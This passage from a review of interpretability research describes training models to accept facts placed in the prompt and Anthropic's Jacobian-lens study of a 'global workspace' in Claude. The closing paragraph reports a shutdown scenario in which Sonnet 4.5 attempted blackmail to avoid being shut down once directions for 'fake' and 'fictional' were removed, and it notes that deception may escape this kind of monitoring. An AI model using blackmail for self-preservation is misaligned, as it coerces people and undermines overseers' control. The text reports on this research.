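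*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method that falls between prompting and implanting. A model was trained on documents that treated the facts listed in a marked part of the prompt as true, with only 200 to 500 documents for each fact. It accepted such facts more firmly than an ordinary prompted model, but gave them up more easily in an argument than 25 comparison models that had each learned one fact from 10,000 documents. Separate tests are therefore needed for how widely a model uses a fact and how well it holds on to it.

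### States a model can put into words

The experiments so far test whether one piece of information can reach a particular task. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for states inside Claude that can reach many tasks at once. They borrowed the idea from global workspace theory. On this theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that work largely separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can use. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

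Its main tool, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds a direction in the activation vectors for each token in the model's vocabulary. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ for the token at position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's vector for that token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in h_ℓ,t changes h_final,t′. The average covers many positions in a thousand passages. Combining J_ℓ with the step that turns the last layer's vector into word scores shows which words a vector at layer ℓ generally makes more likely.

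Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 3 in two passages and leaves it unchanged in a third. The average effect is 2, so that direction is associated with "spider" in general. If a push instead raises the score by 3 in one passage and lowers it by 3 in another, the average effect is zero, and the lens would not associate that direction with "spider".

The researchers call the part of an activation made up of a few of these directions its J-space component. About 25 directions are usually active at once, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the vectors. They matter mainly in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network.

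To test what these states do, the researchers swapped one for another. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally continues with "8", and the direction for "spider" is active although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this direction with the one for "ant", the model continued with "6". Over 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the answer that fit the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answers, which suggests that the direction for "ant" led to "6" rather than merely containing it.

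The lens also showed intermediate results appearing in order across the layers. To compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 has to find 21 and then 42 before it can reach 49. The direction for 21 came to the top of the list about 70% of the way through the layers, the one for 42 somewhat later, and the one for 49 only near the end. The model produced both intermediate results in a usable order within a single pass, whereas models in Balesni's experiments with invented facts had failed to do this with even one.

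A single state could also serve several tasks. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. For countries, this is good evidence that the network uses the state across many tasks. The failures are harder to interpret, because the lens may have found only part of the state the model uses for numbers.

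Some tasks didn't depend on these states. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages whose language was clear but never named, then swapped the direction for that language with the direction for another. The table shows one example.

| Task with a Spanish passage | Normal answer | Answer after replacing "Spanish" with "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
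| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through, after the researchers insert a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The "Spanish" direction was active in all four tasks, but it affected only naming the language and working out an author from it. The results were similar for eight passages. Researchers using only a probe would have found the same information in every case and missed this difference.

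Another experiment used passages with lines of roughly equal length. Claude continued them with line breaks at about the right width, but no number was active in the J-space, and altering the numbers there did not affect the line breaks. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, the number became active and Claude answered "46". Replacing the forties with the sixties changed the answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the number, the same replacement changed the answer from "F" to "S".

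Claude's information about line width reached the tasks that needed it, so the case differs from that of an ordinary speaker, who uses a grammar but can't retrieve its rules just because someone asks. The state that controls the line breaks might supply the width when a question calls for it, or the model might count the characters separately for each task, in which case that state could still be isolated. To find out which, researchers would have to alter the state and see whether Claude's report of the width also changed.

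Something similar happened with grammar. When Claude had to predict the next word of a passage that called for an adjective, it chose one ("unacceptable"), but the word "adjective" didn't appear among the active directions. When Claude was asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three places in the passage. A state that helps Claude choose an adjective may therefore deserve the label "adjective" but have less reach than the state that helps Claude name the part of speech.

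The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to produce next. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model's ability to judge whether a text was positive or negative hardly changed. Claude's performance on arithmetic problems fell less when it wrote out its working, as we would expect if writing can partly replace an internal state.

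Gurnee and colleagues say that they have no evidence that processing outside the J-space consists of encapsulated modules, so we shouldn't conclude that all of it is isolated. Their lens could also miss a widely used state that takes a longer phrase to express, because it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. They also suggest that we could define a model's "automatic" tasks as those that don't need the J-space, which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks can do without it. Similarly, the method partly builds in a connection between J-lens directions and speech. It is more surprising that the same directions affect reasoning that the model doesn't put into words.

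The detailed results come from Anthropic's own models. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes comments from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed a version of workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they discussed the work with one of the researchers during the study, which changed partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny is useful, but it isn't an independent replication.

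In the same study, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a test in which it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active in the model. When the researchers removed these directions, the share of runs in which the model said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. The directions had affected both what the model said and what it did, so it was informative to describe them as representing the situation as artificial. But the researchers warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might not pass through the J-space, so an engineer who finds no sign of deception there can't conclude that the model isn't deceiving anyone.
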